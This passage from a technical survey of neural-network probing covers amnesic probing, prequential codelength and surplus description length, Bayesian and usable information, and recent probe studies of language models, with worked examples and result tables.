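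Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five types on three tasks: tracking whether a binary string has an odd number of ones (parity), composing permutations of three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. When Jiang deleted one direction and refitted the probe, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, which repeats three steps:

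1. Fit a linear probe to the activations.
2. Delete the direction it uses.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and continue until no linear probe beats chance or a limit of 100 directions is reached.

Deleting all these directions from the running network tests whether it still works without any information a linear probe could read. Jiang credits this approach, called amnesic probing, to Elazar and colleagues (2021), and compares each result with the result of deleting a random subspace of the same size.

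On parity and permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9 per cent of the networks' accuracy above chance. Deleting the full subspace removed 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random subspaces removed at most 3.9 per cent. Chance accuracy is 0.50 for parity and 0.17 for permutations.

| Task and network | Refitted probe's accuracy | Loss of task accuracy above chance | Loss with a random subspace |
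|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 0.184 | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.512 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.859 | 96.5% | 0.0% |

The two Mamba-2 results are the most convincing, because the probe fell almost to chance and the network lost nearly all its ability. The LSTM result is much weaker than its large drop suggests. A new probe could still read the parity with 86 per cent accuracy, so by Jiang's argument the drop does not show that the network needed what the probe read. In one of the four Mamba parity runs, the procedure removed the property after 23 directions, but the network still solved the task.

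The random control matters most when the procedure deletes much of the layer. On the bracket task, deleting 100 of a transformer's 128 directions reduced performance by 93 per cent with the probe's subspace and by 59 per cent with a random one. Deleting 32 directions gave a much clearer difference, with reductions of 83 and 4 per cent.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity. Deleting 256 directions removed 71 per cent of Pythia-160M's accuracy above chance and 89 per cent of Mamba-130M's, compared with 2.4 and 1.3 per cent for random subspaces. But a probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained combinations, so many of these tests were incomplete.

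The method removes only what linear probes can read, which seriously limits its use with MLP probes. Jiang cites Ravfogel and colleagues (2022), who found that blocking one non-linear predictor did not protect against another. In the Othello example, deleting either the disc's owner or the player to move from the activations would hide the disc's colour from an MLP probe. But it would also remove information the network needs for other reasons, so a drop in accuracy would not show that the network uses colour.

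Some studies test both how simply a network encodes information and whether it uses that information. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) measures codelength on real and control tasks for a time-series model, then uses linear erasure to look for causal evidence. By contrast, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses linear probes to look for a model's beliefs in its hidden states, and acknowledges that the probes cannot show whether those beliefs play a causal role in the model's predictions.

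### Rankings that change with the number of labels

Even as a measure of simplicity, codelength depends on how many labels the researcher has. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain this with a curve that plots a probe's held-out loss against the number of training labels. The held-out loss for a given data set is the height of the curve at that data set's size, and the prequential codelength is the area under the curve up to that size. If the curves for two representations cross, which one scores better depends on the size of the data set.

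This is easy to calculate in one of their examples, where each input has 100 random bits and its label is 1 if an unknown subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Representation A is a single bit that equals the label 90 per cent of the time. Representation B is the 100 bits themselves. Suppose the probe for A knows the error rate, and the probe for B starts with a uniform prior over all $2^{100}$ subsets.

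With A, every label takes 0.469 bits, however many came before. With B, almost every label takes a full bit until the probe has seen about 100 labels, which identify the subset. After that, each label takes almost no bits.

| Number of labels | Codelength with A, bits | Codelength with B, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 50 |
| 100 | 47 | about 100 |
| 213 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 100 |

B has the lower held-out loss from about 100 labels, but its total code is shorter only with more than 213, because the total includes the early labels, which B predicted less well.

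The same thing happened when Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo that Voita and Titov had used. Loss and codelength are in nats:

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Held-out loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Held-out loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

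The context-free layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest with the larger data set. A researcher with a small data set could therefore conclude that context makes parts of speech harder to extract, when it only makes them slower to learn at first.

Comparisons between a linear probe and an MLP depend on the number of labels for the same reason. Suppose an MLP has 1,000 more well-determined weights and can eventually save 0.02 bits per label. Ignoring constants that depend on the prior, its extra penalty is about $500\log_2 n$ bits. With 100,000 labels, the MLP saves 2,000 bits but adds a penalty of about 8,300 bits, so the linear probe has the shorter code. The MLP's code is shorter only above about 470,000 labels.

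### Choosing a target loss

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss that counts as solving the task. Let $L(i)$ be the probe's expected loss after training on $i$ labels, and let $\varepsilon$ be the target. The surplus description length is the area of the curve above that target:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the smallest number of labels at which $L(i)$ is no more than $\varepsilon$. Once the probe has reached the target, neither this number nor the surplus description length depends on the size of the data set. Before then, the data give only a lower bound on each. For ELMo with a target of 0.1 nats, the surplus description length was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 nats for layer 2. Layer 0 had not reached the target after 474,838 labels, so its surplus description length was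 at least 40,883 nats.

The researcher has to choose the target $\varepsilon$, and this choice can matter as much as the number of labels. In the example with 100 bits, a target of 0.1 bits gives B a surplus of about 90 bits and A an infinite one, since A's loss never falls below 0.469. A target of 0.5 bits gives A no surplus and B about 49 bits. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the target, which is sensible for choosing a representation to build on. For interpreting a network, a fixed target at least makes the choice visible, but nothing in the network determines what the target should be.

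Surplus description length still depends on the probe's architecture and training. Whitney and colleagues suggest that future work might combine several probes by switching between them or by using a Bayesian prior.

### Information relative to an agent

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, treat the probe as an agent with a prior, and ask how much the representation helps that agent after it has seen $N$ labelled examples, $\mathbf{d}_N$. They define the Bayesian mutual information between a representation $R$ and a property $T$ as

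$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = H_\theta(T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, \mathbf{d}_N)$$

The first term is the agent's average loss when predicting the property without the representation, and the second is its average loss with the representation. The agent's beliefs determine the predictions, but the averages use the true distribution of the data. An agent with false beliefs can therefore get negative information. Suppose $R$ and $T$ are independent fair coin tosses, but the agent believes that they match two-thirds of the time. Its average loss is 1 bit without $R$ and 1.085 bits with it, so the information is −0.085 bits.

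Processing a representation can never increase its ordinary mutual information with a property, which is also never negative. Bayesian mutual information can increase, because processing can make the property easier for the agent to learn. This gives a precise meaning to "ease of extraction", which Pimentel and his co-authors left undefined in 2020.

Usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020 and also call $\mathcal{V}$-information, limits the kind of probe instead of the data. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, it is

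$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log q(T)] \;-\; \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log q(T \mid R)]$$

It depends on which predictors the family contains, but not on how probable each one is beforehand or how many labels it takes to find the best. The 100-bit example shows the difference, in bits per label, for an unknown subset of at least two bits:

| Measure | A: noisy copy of the label | B: the 100 bits |
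|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.53 | 1 |
| Usable information, linear probes | 0.53 | 0 |
| Usable information, probes that can compute any parity | 0.53 | 1 |
| Bayesian mutual information after 50 labels | 0.53 | about 0 |
| Bayesian mutual information after 200 labels | 0.53 | about 1 |

Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under regularity conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches usable information as $N$ grows. This limit equals ordinary mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution. The width of a Gaussian prior does not affect the limit, though it still affects the total codelength. The limit also does not reflect how hard the task is to learn, so a single value at large $N$ does not measure complexity.

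Adding up the expected Bayesian mutual information before each label gives the expected number of bits that the representation saves over the whole data set. Plotting the individual values is more informative than reporting only the total, because the plot shows whether the curves for two representations cross.

Pimentel and Cotterell object that surplus description length grows without limit when measured against the true entropy of the labels, a version Whitney and colleagues had described as bounded. The objection is correct for ordinary continuous weights. A regular probe with $k$ weights has an excess loss of about $k/(2i)$ nats after $i$ labels, and the sum over $n$ labels grows like $\tfrac{k}{2}\ln n$. Setting the target slightly above the best achievable loss removes the problem. If the target is 0.01 nats higher and the probe has 1,000 weights, the sum stops growing after about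 50,000 labels.

Pimentel and Cotterell used linear probes and MLPs with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 10 on every weight. They trained these probes on 50 data set sizes in each of four languages. For English, ALBERT's representations gave more information than BERT's or RoBERTa's. When there were few labels for grammatical relations, all three gave negative information, while the context-free fastText vectors gave positive information.

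They attribute the negative values to high-dimensional representations combined with a weak prior. However, they approximated each posterior by its peak, which amounts to ordinary training with weight decay. Averaging over the posterior would probably have made predictions from few labels less confident, so some of the negative information may come from the approximation rather than from the agent's prior.

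Bayesian mutual information still does not show what information the network uses. It is defined relative to an agent, which here is the researcher's probe, and the functions that are easy for the probe to learn may differ from those that are easy for the network's later layers.

### Codelength and Bayesian probes in recent studies

Researchers still report codelengths for probes, mostly with the online code. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform codelength by the online one to compare phonological features across languages. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code to study how language models encode gender. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) apply the online code to an explanation method's word scores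 instead of to activations.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Bayesian probes variationally, with a sparsity-inducing prior, on 50 training runs of Pythia models. The runs covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. For seven linguistic tasks, they divided each probe's codelength by the codelength for the same model before training. The ratio began to improve after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and levelled off at about 10,000. Its final value was similar for all sizes on syntactic tasks, but 5 to 10 percentage points lower for the larger models on semantic tasks. The study shows that codelength is practical for following a model through training, but its probes were linear, so it does not measure the complexity of non-linear probes.

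Other Bayesian probes estimate uncertainty, as the Gaussian process probes do. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, fit Bayesian linear regressions that predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, with separate regressions for questions that the model answered correctly and incorrectly. They set the prior and noise widths with MacKay's evidence procedure, then use the regressions' likelihoods to predict whether a new answer is correct. The AUROC on multiple-choice questions was:

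| Model | Model's own confidence | Raw activations | Best Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.8112 | 0.8119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.8289 | 0.8291 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.7947 | 0.7956 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.7694 | 0.7700 |

The Bayesian regressions improved on raw activations by less than 0.001 for every model. Most of the advantage over the model's own confidence therefore comes from using the activations at all.

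Current work often uses MLP probes, but rarely with an explicit prior over their weights. There may be no published example from 2025 or 2026 on a current language model. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses MLP probes with 46 million to 86 million parameters on models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 4. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) compares linear and MLP probes. It uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the best layer, which doesn't involve a distribution over the probe's weights.

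### Why Bayesian MLP probes are rare

Computation is probably not the main obstacle. A mean-field posterior doubles the number of trained parameters, so the largest probe in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* would have about 172 million, less than 1 per cent of the 31 billion in the model it probes. Sampling from the posterior of such a probe would take far more computation, but a variational or prequential code would be practical. It is unclear whether a mean-field posterior would be accurate enough at that size.

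A Bayesian probe is harder to tune than an ordinary MLP because a bad prior can distort the codelength without lowering validation accuracy. Researchers therefore can't detect it the way they usually detect a bad choice of regularisation or stopping point in an MLP, which is by a drop in that accuracy. Checking several prior widths and coordinate systems takes extra work and may show that the comparison is inconclusive.

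Many studies also do not need the measurement. A hallucination detector has to work well on new text, including text unlike its training data, but it does not matter whether the probe or the network did the last step of the computation. In studies of what the network uses, a linear probe with control tasks, followed by an intervention and a refitted probe, usually provides more direct evidence than a Bayesian MLP.

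A Bayesian MLP is most useful when a linear probe fails and a flexible one succeeds. *KA2L* (2026), for example, reports that an MLP detects a model's uncertainty much better than a linear probe, with an AUROC of up to 0.91, and concludes that non-linear relationships in the hidden states are necessary for detecting subtle signals. Comparing codelengths under several priors would show whether the improvement is large enough to justify the probe's hidden layers. The comparison would not show whether the probed network computes those relationships itself, but would help distinguish a property that is nearly available from one that the probe mostly had to learn.
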